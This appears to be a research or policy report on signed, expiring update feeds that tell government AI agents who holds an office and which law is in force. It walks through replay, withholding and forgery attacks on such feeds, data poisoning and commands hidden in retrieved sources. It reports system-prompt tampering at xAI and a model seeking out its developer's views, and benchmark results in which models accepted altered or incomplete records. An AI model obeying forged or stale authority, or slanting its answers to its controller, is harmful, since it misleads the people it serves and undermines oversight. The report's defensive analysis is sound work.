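The filter requires one date, but a case may involve several. Suppose a contractor's scaffolding collapses in August and the Director orders a suspension in November. Whether the contractor did anything wrong may depend on the rules in force in August, while whether the board must countersign depends on those in force in November. If the text pattern extracts the August date from the order, the filter will return the old procedure, and the agent will skip the board's countersignature.

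Newer law can, as an exception, govern earlier events. China's rules allow this for the Civil Code, for instance where it fills a gap in the older law or protects the parties better. German criminal courts compare the law at the time of the offence with the law at sentencing and apply the more lenient one. Huang and colleagues conclude that filtering by date can't settle such cases, because someone first has to decide which event counts and whether an exception applies.

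A court decision can change the law without changing the statute's wording. A date filter would then return the same text for dates before and after the ruling. The text of an overruled decision also stays the same, so the decision will appear as good law in a collection unless someone has recorded the overruling.

Models have trouble with such changes even when the question explains them. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) includes 100 multiple-choice questions about changes in Korean law. Of these, 48 involve a changed precedent and 44 involve a ruling that a statute was unconstitutional. Each question describes a judgment and the change in the law, then asks when the conduct and the trial would have to take place for a court to reach a similar result. Every model did worse when the earlier rule governed. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort got 43% of those questions right, compared with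 75% when the new rule governed. Llama 3.3 70B got none right under the earlier rule and 62% under the new one. These figures combine all the kinds of change, so they don't show how much harder precedents are than statutes. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which models struggled to identify overruled decisions even when the documents explicitly stated the overruling.

The most basic limit is the accuracy of the dates in the collection. Some amendments take effect before the gazette prints them. The consolidation study left out five gazette documents containing such amendments because the website it used as its standard never records them as of their true date. A collection can therefore be complete on the day an agent acts and later prove wrong about the law in force that day.

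A model is unlikely to notice a wrong date in a legal document it is given. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU acts affect one another, for example by repealing an earlier act or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% correctly from memory and 97.5% when given the right documents. The researchers then altered details in the documents, such as effective dates and the territory a rule covers, and told the models they could disregard text that seemed misleading. Gemini's accuracy fell to 14.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

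Larger models were not safer. GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% on the altered documents, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.8%. The low scores are understandable, because an agency wants its agent to follow the statute it is given, and a false date in an otherwise genuine text gives little reason for suspicion.

A second model that checks the agent's work may also miss the error. The models Shah and colleagues tested missed replaced documents even when the record was incomplete and the models were told only that it contained no replacement, which was true. Shah and colleagues also compared the models with a plain lookup in the record, which necessarily catches all the replacements the record contains and no others.

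The October amendment gave the licensing agency's old suspension rule an end date. If nobody has entered that date in the collection, software will normally treat the old rule as still in force, so the rule will pass the test $s_v \le t < e_v$ for any day in November. The filter will then give the agent the old rule, and the agent will suspend licences without asking the board.

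## What a trusted update feed would contain and how an AI would check it

An update feed is a source that an agency configures its AI system to trust for current officeholders and current law. The licensing agent needs one to check who is Director and what the suspension rule requires, and a forger must not be able to imitate it.

Digital signatures protect the feed against forgery. The issuer of a record, such as the ministry that appoints the Director, keeps a secret number called a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the text of the record to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text, and changing a single character makes the check fail. A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record was true when the issuer signed it or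 that it is still true.

### What the two records contain

The table gives an invented example of each record as it might look at 08:00 on 15 September, shortly before Joan Pike replaces Peter Hale as Director of the licensing agency.

| Field | Record for the office | Record for the provision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Director of Contractor Licensing | Contractor Licensing Act, section 14 (suspension) |
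| Content | Joan Pike, login account 2207 | Full wording, including the board's countersignature |
| Basis | Appointed | Amended |
| Legal instrument | Appointment Order 31 | Amending Act 12 |
| Start | 15 September 2026, 12:00 | 1 October 2026, 00:00 |
| End | 15 September 2030, 12:00 | None set |
| Issuer | Ministry's appointments office | Legislature's publications office |
| Sequence number | 58 | 212 |
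| Expiry | 16 September 2026, 08:00 | 16 September 2026, 08:00 |
| Signature | Made with the appointments office's key | Made with the publications office's key |

The office record includes a login account because orders reach the agent from accounts, and two people can share a name. The basis could also be "elected" or "acting", which matters because an acting Director may lack some of the powers of an appointed one. The record must also be able to show that the office is vacant, so that the agent can tell an empty post from a missing record. Hossain and colleagues could discard vacancies and overlapping terms when they built their test set, but an agency has to deal with them.

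Pike's term has legal effect until its end date in 2030, but the agent may rely on this copy of the record only until it expires the next morning. By then the issuer has to sign a fresh copy with a higher sequence number, even if nothing has changed.

Each record should also list earlier officeholders or earlier wordings of the law, with their dates. The agent needs this history to judge an order that Hale signed in August, and a search that filters the law by date needs the old text. The history has to be in the newest record because the agent will reject older records as possible attempts to deceive it.

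### The check, step by step

Ordinary software should verify the signature before the model reads an order. Verification requires exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which language models are poorly suited to.

1. **Authenticate the issuer.** The software verifies the signature with a public key that the agency installed when it set up the agent. It also checks that this issuer is responsible for this subject, since the legislature's publications office has no business appointing a Director.
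2. **Check the sequence number.** If the record's number *n* is lower than *N*, the highest number the agent has accepted for that subject, the software rejects the record and reports a possible replay.
3. **Check the expiry.** The software accepts the record only if the present time is earlier than the expiry.
4. **Test the effective dates.** The software finds the entry for which $s \le t < e$, where *s* and *e* are its start and end and *t* is the time the agency's login system received the order. The sender's account has to match the holder's.
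5. **Test the order against the version in force.** From October, this includes checking that the board has countersigned.
6. **Act or hold.** If every test succeeds, the agent suspends the licence and stores the order with the sequence numbers of both records. Otherwise it holds the order and alerts a human official.

The expiry test uses the present time, but the effective-date test uses the time the order was received, so a delay in processing doesn't change who had authority. The login system has to supply the time of receipt, because a former Director could write an earlier time on an order. The present time has to come from the agency's clock, because a model can be wrong about what year it is, as van Adrichem and colleagues found.

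Part of the fifth step may need judgement, for example if the statute allows suspension only for a "serious" breach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful division of work, in which a machine-learning component can deny an act, refer it to a person or require a further approval, but can't turn a refusal into permission. On the same principle, the licensing agent's model could hold an order that had passed the software's checks, but could not carry out one that the software had rejected.

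### Replayed and withheld records

A valid signature alone doesn't stop two kinds of attack. One is a replay, in which someone presents an old record that was once genuine. Suppose Hale keeps a copy of the last record that lists Hale as Director. Its signature will always be valid, but an agent that has already accepted record 58 can reject the copy at once because its sequence number is lower. The expiry would also stop it eventually. A newly installed agent has no earlier number to compare, so it depends on the expiry for its first record.

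In the other attack, someone withholds the new record. If record 58 never reaches the agent, record 57 is still the highest it has seen, so the sequence test passes and only the expiry limits how long the attack can work.

Software companies face the same two problems. An attacker who keeps a computer on an old version of a program can exploit flaws that the maker has already fixed. Work on The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, began in 2009 after its originators found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software. Its specification uses version numbers to counter replay, which it calls a "rollback attack", and expiry dates to counter withholding, which it calls a "freeze attack".

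Under the specification, a computer stores the last version number it accepted where a restart won't erase it. If the small file that identifies the latest release later arrives with a lower number, the computer stops and reports a possible rollback. An equal number means that nothing has changed. If the number is higher but the file has expired, the computer reports a possible freeze.

If records expire often, someone has to sign new ones constantly, and a key in constant use is easier to steal. The Update Framework therefore uses separate keys. The keys for approving software stay offline, while an automated process uses an online key to re-sign a short timestamp file, which in effect confirms the latest list of approved files.

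In a feed built this way, an official would sign the record of Pike's appointment once, with a key kept in a safe, and a server would confirm every few hours that this record was still the latest. The 24-hour expiry would apply to the confirmation, and the record itself would last longer, perhaps a month. An intruder who stole the server's key could make an old appointment look current until its record expired, but could not forge a record appointing a new Director.

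The framework also guards against a mixture of old and new files. An attacker might let the new Director's record through but supply the old suspension rule, so the agent would know who holds the office but be wrong about the law. To prevent this, a signed list gives the current version number of every file, and the computer rejects any file that doesn't match. It also rejects a new list that omits a file from the previous list.

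An intruder can use sequence numbers to block genuine updates. If the intruder briefly controls a signing key and issues record 1,000,000, the agent will treat the genuine record 59 as a replay. The Update Framework handles this by having each computer delete the stored files that contain the inflated numbers when the owners replace the stolen key.

No design can guarantee that updates arrive, because an attacker who controls the connection can always block them. The framework ensures that the computer detects when updates have stopped, but whoever builds the system decides how it responds.

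### A handover at noon

Pike takes over from Hale at noon on 15 September, and the ministry publishes record 58 that morning. A suspension that Hale orders at 11:58 is valid, even if the agent only reaches it at 12:02. The agent holds any order Hale sends at 12:02, but carries out one that Pike sends in the same minute. An order from Pike at 11:58 would have come too early. Because each term includes its first instant and excludes its last, the agency never has two Directors at once, or none. The amendment takes effect in October, so none of these orders needs the board's countersignature.

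A sudden dismissal is harder to handle. Suppose the ministry has no handover planned, renews Hale's record at 11:55 for another 24 hours, and then dismisses Hale at noon. It signs a record listing Pike at 12:01, but an accomplice of Hale's blocks the agent's connection to the feed. At 12:02 the agent still holds a record with a valid signature, the highest sequence number it has seen, and almost 24 hours until it expires, so the agent carries out Hale's orders until 11:55 the next day. If the record had been valid for one hour, the agent would have stopped at 12:55.

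In general, let *h* be the time of the change, *i* the last time the issuer signed a record listing the former holder, and *L* the life of that record. The agent can go on obeying the former holder for at most

$$(i - h) + L$$

In Hale's case this is 24 hours minus five minutes. When the connection returns, the agent can compare the times of its stored orders with the start of Pike's term and flag the ones it should not have carried out.

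Making messages expire sooner reduces this risk, but the agent then stops sooner when the feed fails for innocent reasons. Sigstore, a project that makes tools for signing software, describes the same problem for software in *Why does it need to be so TUF?* and calls these expiring messages "exploding timestamps". If one expires without a replacement, the program can stop working or show a warning, which users often ignore. The post advises publishers to renew two or three times as often as necessary, to raise an alert at each failed renewal, and to allow several failures before anything stops.

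The table applies that advice with three renewals per lifetime. The last column is a range because the feed may fail just after a renewal or just before one.

| Life of each record | Issuer renews every | Longest the agent could obey a former Director if someone withholds new records | How long the feed can fail before the agent stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | 1 day | 3 days | 2 to 3 days |
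| 24 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours | 16 to 24 hours |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 40 to 60 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 4 to 6 minutes |

Sigstore describes expiring timestamps as probably worthwhile for critical systems that already have staff on call day and night, but probably not for a lone developer with a small computer under the desk. A licensing agency falls in between. If its records expired after an hour, a server failure on a Saturday night would stop all suspensions until someone repaired the server. An attacker could also stop them just by cutting the connection. But officials can enter urgent suspensions by hand, so letting records expire after a few hours seems reasonable.

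The right choice is different where no human can step in. Blycha and colleagues describe an imaginary search-and-rescue drone that loses contact in the mountains. It keeps working under the rules it loaded before launch until its authority lapses at limits set in the mission plan, whereas a one-hour limit could end a rescue halfway.

Expiry also doesn't help when the issuer itself is out of date. If nobody tells the appointments office about Hale's dismissal for two weeks, its server will keep renewing Hale's record, and *i* − *h* alone will be two weeks. This delay can be far longer for statutes. Germany's official text of its telecommunications privacy act had a 14-month lag, and compared with that, it hardly matters whether a record lasts an hour or a day. An issuer can avoid the delay for most amendments by publishing the new wording with its start date as soon as the legislature passes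 it.

### Which existing sources could supply the records

Wikidata comes closest to the office record. It gives the post, the holder and the dates of the term in a form software can read. Phukan and colleagues used it to automatically collect cases where an official's term ended, such as Markwayne Mullin's departure from the US Senate on 23 March 2026. However, volunteers maintain the entries, no issuer signs them on the office's behalf, and a little-known licensing Director may not appear.

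Several governments offer better data on legislation. Blycha and colleagues surveyed services that let software retrieve the law, and they don't mention any signature on the data. They also warn that an amended version may appear only after the amendment has taken effect, and that most registers don't notify software when the law changes. The US service govinfo does list documents added or updated since a chosen date, including newly enacted laws.

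Gazettes are the official journals in which governments publish laws and often appointments. They carry more legal weight but are harder for software to use, as the attempt to consolidate German statutes showed. Singapore's official website shows past versions of statutes, but the authoritative text is still in the Government Gazette.

US states have gone furthest in authenticating electronic legal texts. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011) is a model statute for states to adopt. If a state designates an electronic version of its law as official, the publisher must give users a way to check that their copy is unaltered. Courts then presume that an authenticated text is an accurate copy. Each state can choose its own authentication technology, such as digital signatures.

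But authentication under the act doesn't show that a law is current. The act defines legal material to include constitutions, statutes and agency rules "whether or not in effect", because lawyers also need reliable copies of repealed law. The suspension rule from before October could therefore still pass a state's authenticity check in November. The act doesn't list appointments, although a state can add categories.

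| Source | Dated | Machine-readable | Signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikidata's officeholder data | Start and end of terms | Yes | No |
| Australia's Federal Register of Legislation | Returns federal law as in force on a chosen date | Yes | None described |
| New Zealand's legislation service | Lists each version of an Act | Yes, in a trial service | None described |
| US electronic Code of Federal Regulations | Returns regulations as of a chosen date | Yes | None described |
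| Singapore Statutes Online | Displays past versions | No published interface | None described |
| State law under the uniform act | Covers current and former law | Depends on the state | Requires a way to verify the text, not necessarily a signature |

None of these sources provides a signed record with an expiry date for an office or a legal provision. Adding signatures need not be expensive. *UELMA Enactments*, a table from the American Association of Law Libraries, puts California's cost of adopting the uniform act at $135,000 to $165,000 for setup and $40,000 to $70,000 a year. It lists no fiscal impact for Arizona.

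States are still adopting the act. Oklahoma's version became law in May 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2258* (2025), and Justia's *Uniform Electronic Legal Materials Act* (2025) shows that Arkansas's took effect on 1 January 2026. An agent that works across states may need a different check for each. To limit this, the Montana Legislature's *HB 111* (2025) includes compatibility with other states' methods among its standards.

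### Whether a model would notice a gap in the record

The November 2026 test by Shah and colleagues gives agencies little reason to hope that a capable model would notice when a register has missed a change. They tested four models on 48 replaced internet standards, after deleting half of the replacements from the record. The models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new standards, yet the faulty record led Gemini 3.1 Pro to miss nearly every outdated citation.

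The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each model caught. The last three columns use the same incomplete record but present it differently.

| Model | Texts only | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
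| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The models usually had enough information to catch the error, but the record led them to miss it. In most of the missed cases, they raised no objection. The reply format may explain part of this. When the researchers let the models report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 14 of the 24 cases, but no other model did so in more than three.

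With a complete record, each model caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The record also made the models less likely to wrongly flag standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5, for example, flagged eight of 48 such standards when it had only the texts and none when it also had the record. A simple lookup would have done as well on both measures, so the models added little when the record was complete. They usually repeated the record's errors when it was incomplete.

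Twenty-four cases from one technical field are a small sample, and newer models may do better. But when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements, every model again caught fewer outdated citations with the record than without it.

In the damaged record, a missing entry made an old document look current. The most useful lesson for a feed is to reverse that default. If its records expire, a rule counts as in force only while the issuer keeps signing a record that lists it. If the publications office stops renewing the old record because of the October amendment and the new one gets lost, the agent will find no valid record and hold the order. This still depends on the publications office knowing about the amendment.

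### A proposed registry for the authority of AI agents

The most detailed proposal for machine-readable legal authority is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026. It would register every AI agent and tie it to an identified person or organisation that is accountable for it. Contracts and mandates, partly written as code, would define what the agent may do. Separate software called the legal interlock would check each action against these contracts and mandates before the agent could take it. The interlock would then allow the action, deny it, refer it to a person, or forward it to another system for a decision.

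AULA would normally apply the version of legislation in force at the time of the act, and it would log which version it used. Blycha and colleagues argue that a legal record needs to show both when a provision applied to the act and which version was in force when the software evaluated it. This matters when a legislature changes the law retroactively. A suspension in August might have been lawful under the law published at the time but not under a later statute that also covers August. With both details recorded, the agency can show that its agent followed the law as it stood at the time.

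The design also faces the expiry trade-off. The registry would sign its records, so another organisation could verify an agent's authority from a stored copy without contacting the registry. If someone revokes the authority and the other organisation doesn't find out, it can keep relying on the authority until the validity period ends, so that period limits how long a revoked authority can still work.

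AULA as it stands would not supply the licensing agency's office record, because its public records contain no names. They would show that an agent is registered and that nobody has revoked its authority, but the details of who may instruct it would stay in private instruments. The proposal does cover one kind of handover, the transfer of an Accountable Officer's responsibility. Australian defence policy requires a named Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI and a document for each transfer. Under AULA, the transfer would take effect as a signed amendment to the agent's mandate.

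Most of this is still a design. Blycha and colleagues have yet to specify the messages agents would use to prove their authority, define the threats the system must withstand, or report results from simulations now under way. The best evidence they cite is for a simpler system at Flinders University in Australia, which placed fixed rules and source checks between users and four leading models. It improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses, but it only gave advice. An earlier version used a fixed list of sources, so the researchers didn't test what happened when an entry expired.

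### Compared with a line in the system prompt

The easiest alternative, which the agency can use today, is to write "Joan Pike has been Director since noon on 15 September 2026" in the agent's system prompt, with the current suspension rule below it. Feng, Chen and colleagues found that models use facts in a prompt fairly well. But the line never expires, so if Pike leaves and nobody edits the prompt, the agent will keep obeying Pike, much as Anthropic's notice about export controls would have stayed wrong without a revision.

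An agency can fix much of this without cryptography by adding a "valid until" date to the line and having ordinary software stop the agent when that date passes. Someone then has to confirm the Director's name every week or every day, which is little work for one agent and two facts.

A sequence number protects against mistakes that a date may miss, such as staff restoring yesterday's configuration, and with it yesterday's Director, after a system failure. A signature is valuable when many people handle the information. Anyone who can edit the prompt can change whom the agent obeys, and the prompt contains no proof of who made the edit. If fifty agencies have agents that deal with the Director, a feed lets the ministry sign one record instead of relying on fifty people to make the same edit correctly.

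The two methods can work together. The software can verify the feed and then write the current Director's name and the current rule into the prompt for each order, so the model receives two short facts and never handles the signatures. The software should present these facts as information, not instructions. Blycha and colleagues report that one system that treated every source in its registry as authoritative became more vulnerable to commands hidden in those sources, until its developers added a further check.

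A record that passes every test shows only that someone with the right key signed it recently. If that person lists the wrong Director, the agent will obey the wrong one, and its log will record that it followed the procedure exactly.

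## Who controls the update feed, and how that control can be divided

Digital signatures stop outsiders from forging a record, but they don't restrain the people who hold the keys. The resulting risk for an AI that serves an office follows from three premises.

1. The AI obeys whoever holds the office.
2. It takes the holder to be whoever the feed lists.
3. One party can write the feed, and nobody else checks the entries.

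That party can therefore choose whom the AI obeys.

An AI that serves an office is designed to obey whoever holds it, but only within the office's powers. The licensing agent can suspend licences and do little else, so someone who controls its feed could put contractors out of work but couldn't raise their taxes. This limit depends on the agent having the right law, which it also gets through a feed.

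The agent could check the news as well as the feed to see who is Director, but every further source it believes gives an impostor another way to deceive it. It is safer to let other sources stop the agent but not authorise anyone. If the feed lists Hale but several newspapers report that Hale has left, the agent pauses Hale's orders and alerts a human official. False news could then halt the agent for a while, but it couldn't put a stranger in charge.

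Whether one party can write the feed unchecked depends on how the government sets it up. The premise that one party can do this is the easiest to make false, and most of the remedies are meant to do so.

Even where all three premises hold, control of the feed may add little power. If a minister can lawfully appoint anyone as Director, the minister already chooses whom the agent obeys. Control matters more where the law sets conditions on the appointment, such as a confirmation vote, because whoever writes the feed could skip them. It matters most where someone other than the feed's controller chooses the officeholder. For example, a ministry that kept the records for elected mayors could make the mayors' AI systems obey people the voters had not elected.

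### Two ways to abuse a feed

The simplest abuse is to name a false successor. Suppose the appointments office signs a record that names a friend of the minister as Director from 1 November, although no appointment order exists. The record passes every check, and the agent starts obeying the friend. Pike, the real Director, will find out as soon as the agent puts one of Pike's orders on hold. The signed record is then good evidence of what the office did.

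The other abuse is to withhold news of a real successor. When the ministry replaces Hale with Pike, the appointments office keeps renewing Hale's record so that it never expires. This abuse is also easier to excuse, because official records can fall behind by accident, which lets the office blame a backlog.

A rule that the AI obey only lawful orders should limit the damage in both cases. Since October a suspension has needed the board's countersignature, so a false Director can't suspend anyone alone. But a party that also writes the law record can publish the pre-October wording as current. The AI would then judge the false Director's order lawful and carry it out.

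It therefore helps to have different bodies sign the two records, as the ministry and the legislature's publications office do in the licensing example. If an abuser had an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each office, the chance of controlling both would be 1%.

### The developer

A company can change which sources its model relies on without changing any update feed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly changed its chatbot Grok in this way during 2025. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes one such change, which became known in February and kept Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on the social network X. xAI blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee.

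On 14 May, another change to the system prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when users asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's record. One employee had made the change, which affected Grok's answers across X. xAI called it unauthorised and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts.

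xAI promised stricter reviews and a monitoring team working day and night, and began to publish its prompts. Newsday found among them an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. An agency makes the same kind of decision when it sets its agent to trust a feed, but here the developer made it for everyone.

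The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July the updates had shifted Grok's answers rightward on more than half of the questions. The prompts' influence was limited, since answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions answered much more neutrally.

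These cases concern political opinions, and none shows a developer naming a false officeholder. Doing so would probably be easier, because a name is a single fact that most models can take from a prompt.

Publishing the prompt doesn't reveal every way a developer can change a model's answers. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI had trained the model further or adjusted its output. A model can also defer to its developer without being instructed to. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis.

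An agency can reduce its dependence on the developer by using ordinary software to determine who is Director, as in the checks on signed records. Retraining the model can't change that software's result, but the developer could still make the model worse at any part of the job that needs judgement.

### The executive

A government can control what an AI takes the law to be without amending any statute. On 18 February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). Under Section 7, the President and the Attorney General supply authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch, and their opinions are "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary reading as the position of the United States, whether in regulations, guidance or litigation, unless one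 of them authorises it.

The order takes its definition of "employees" from federal personnel law, which covers officers and people with civil service appointments. An AI agent is neither, so section 7 doesn't bind it directly, though it does bind the officials who write the agent's instructions. If an agency's lawyers have to follow the Attorney General's reading of a statute, they will presumably give the agent the same reading.

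Suppose the licensing agency worked under a similar order, and the government's chief lawyer decided that the board "countersigns" a suspension if it raises no objection within an hour. The publications office's record of the statute would still be accurate and validly signed. But the agent, following the official interpretation, would suspend licences that no board member had looked at.

Central interpretation has serious arguments in its favor. The order's rationale is that officials who use executive power should answer to voters through the elected President. Without a common reading, two agencies might also apply the same statute in opposite ways. The order requires officials to implement it consistently with applicable law, and courts can still reject the government's reading. But a court usually acts after someone has brought a case, and by then an AI may have applied the reading thousands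 of times.

AI could extend this kind of control well beyond legal opinions. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, describes a model of the president's preferences trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts. Agencies would run their memos and decisions through it. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation published by Goldsmith, Rozenshtein calls such a system an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before acting. White House staff would run its update feed by showing the president a sample of its decisions and asking for corrections.

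Goldsmith doubted that the US government could build this within three to five years, and asked why it would be dictatorial if the president is elected and the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein answered that the question depended heavily on the legal constraint, and that nobody is sure how to build that constraint or whether Congress would require it.

### Whose reading of the law should bind an AI

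O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues discuss that constraint most fully in *Law-Following AI*. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should refuse illegal orders from their principals. They don't expect an agent to obey every law perfectly, and they leave open how it should decide what the law requires.

An agent could rely on its own judgement of the legal texts. This would protect it from a biased official interpretation, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and threaten the stability of the legal order by acting on them. In some cases the law may also have no definite answer.

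They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide, because courts already have the authority to settle disputes about the law. The agent could not, for example, treat an act as lawful on the grounds that it expected to bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon. Similarly, US federal judges who have to predict how a state's highest court would rule can't base the prediction on a state judge being easy to bribe.

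Prediction should also make the law feed harder to abuse. To change the agent's prediction on a well-settled question, a controller would have to hide or invent many court decisions, and lawyers elsewhere could look most of them up. Prediction offers little protection for the October amendment, because no court has interpreted it yet. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court.

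In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask whether Congress could require the executive's AI to refuse a legal interpretation issued by the president, or whether this would intrude on the president's own authority to interpret the law. They don't answer the question. If the president's reading has to prevail, an AI in the executive branch can refuse only orders that the president's own lawyers consider illegal. They therefore ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that writes many of the executive branch's legal opinions, needs reform to stop biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI.

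Giving judges the last word could also concentrate power. If a single district judge could change the interpretation that every law-following AI applied, that judge's mistakes would affect all of those AIs at once, and the judge would face more pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges randomly drawn from around the country should hear such disputes first. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels.

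All these options assume that the law deserves to be obeyed. The preprint *Law-Following AI* (2025) included a question about how to stop authoritarian governments from using law-following AI for repression, but the final list omits it. If a ruler writes the statutes, appoints the judges and runs the feed, an AI that refuses illegal orders will rarely refuse the ruler's orders.

### Publishers, open editors and search providers

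The power of official publishers is less obvious than that of ministers, but an AI may depend on them completely for the text of the law. In August 2025, readers noticed that parts of Article I were missing from the online Constitution Annotated, the Library of Congress's edition of the US Constitution with commentary. The missing text included the limits on suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. The Library attributed the gap to a coding error and restored the text.

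A signature would not have caught this, because the publisher would have signed the incomplete version. Software can't tell an error from a deliberate deletion, but it can hold back a new edition that lacks a section from the last one until a person confirms the change, much as The Update Framework rejects a list that drops a file. The gap did little lasting harm because the Constitution exists in many other copies and many people know what it contains. A similar gap in a licensing statute could more easily go unnoticed, because far fewer people read it.

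Openly edited sources such as Wikidata have no single controller who could impose a false Director for long. However, almost anyone can edit them, and an agent might read a false entry in the few minutes before another volunteer corrects it. A person looking up the Director could check again later, but if the agent has suspended a contractor because of the false entry, the contractor may already have lost a day's work.

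Search providers decide which pages an assistant sees first, even though they don't write them. They can keep a true notice of appointment from the agent by ranking it low, even if it stays online. They can also pass on material that nobody meant as a source of fact. In July 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which became a viral meme. Willison quotes xAI's account that when users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the web and picked up the meme.

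In data poisoning, an attacker exploits the same weakness by planting false statements where a model will find them, either in its future training data or in the pages it retrieves. A signed feed guards against this because the agent no longer takes the Director's name from whatever text it reads. But the agency then has to trust the feed's signers.

### Human officials also rely on announcements

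One objection is that none of this is new. Few officials see their minister sign an appointment. They learn about a new Director from an email or a notice on the ministry's website, and whoever writes the notice could deceive them too.

But human officials have many other channels. They hear from colleagues, read the news, and may have watched the old Director clear a desk that morning. If an email names someone nobody has heard of, one of them will probably telephone the ministry. They also decide separately. Suppose a false notice goes to 20 officials and each has a 20% chance of spotting the problem. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one spots it is

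$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$$

If 20 copies of one model read the same notice with the same instructions, they will tend to accept or reject it together, so the chance stays close to 20%. The numbers are invented. Real officials influence one another, which would lower their figure, and copies of a model can behave somewhat differently, but the gap should still be large in practice. The May change to Grok shows how quickly one edit reaches every user of a deployed model.

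Individual officials can also refuse an order once they understand it. O'Keefe and colleagues note that US law protects federal employees who refuse to break the law, and that those who break it may face prosecution under a later president. Officials also leak information. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. An AI has none of these incentives by default, and its makers will have to design it to keep government secrets.

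The drawback of this resistance is that officials can obstruct a lawful new Director as well as a false one. President Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. Rozenshtein quotes the remark to show how hard the bureaucracy is to command, but argues that this difficulty may help protect the country from tyranny. It is useful that every copy of an agent switches at noon when an office really changes hands, but dangerous that the copies switch just as promptly when the change is false.

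Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which protects against a fault or a hidden loyalty in one company's model. It protects much less against a false feed, because five models instructed to trust the same record will all obey the same wrong person. The models' sources therefore need to be independent too.

### Requiring several signers

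The most direct way to divide control is to require several bodies to sign each record. The Update Framework supports this for software by letting a publisher set how many keys must sign. For the Director's record, the signers might be the ministry, the agency's board, the legislature's clerk, a court registry and the state auditor.

Call a signer captured if someone can make it sign a false record or refuse to sign a true one, whether through bribery, threats or a stolen key. If there are *n* signers, each captured independently with probability *p*, and a record needs *k* signatures, then the chance that an abuser can forge a record is

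$$P(\text{forge}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

To block a true record, the abuser must capture at least $n - k + 1$ signers, leaving fewer than *k* honest ones. The table gives both risks for five signers, using an invented 10% chance of capture for each signer.

| Signatures required | Chance an abuser can forge a record | Chance an abuser can block a true record |
| --- | --- | --- |
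| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

With a single signer, the risks of a forged update and a blocked update would both be 10%. Requiring three of five signatures reduces each risk to about 0.9%. Requiring all five makes the risk of forgery negligible but lets any one signer block an update, and the chance that at least one is captured is about 41%. A signer who is ill or on holiday would also block updates.

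Blocking a new record does less harm if renewals need as many signatures as new records do. When Pike replaces Hale, an abuser who has captured one of five signers can block Pike's record under the rule that requires all five. But the abuser can't renew Hale's record, because the honest signers will stop signing renewals. Once that record expires, the agent obeys nobody and human officials take over. To keep Hale in charge for longer, the abuser would need to capture as many signers as a forgery requires.

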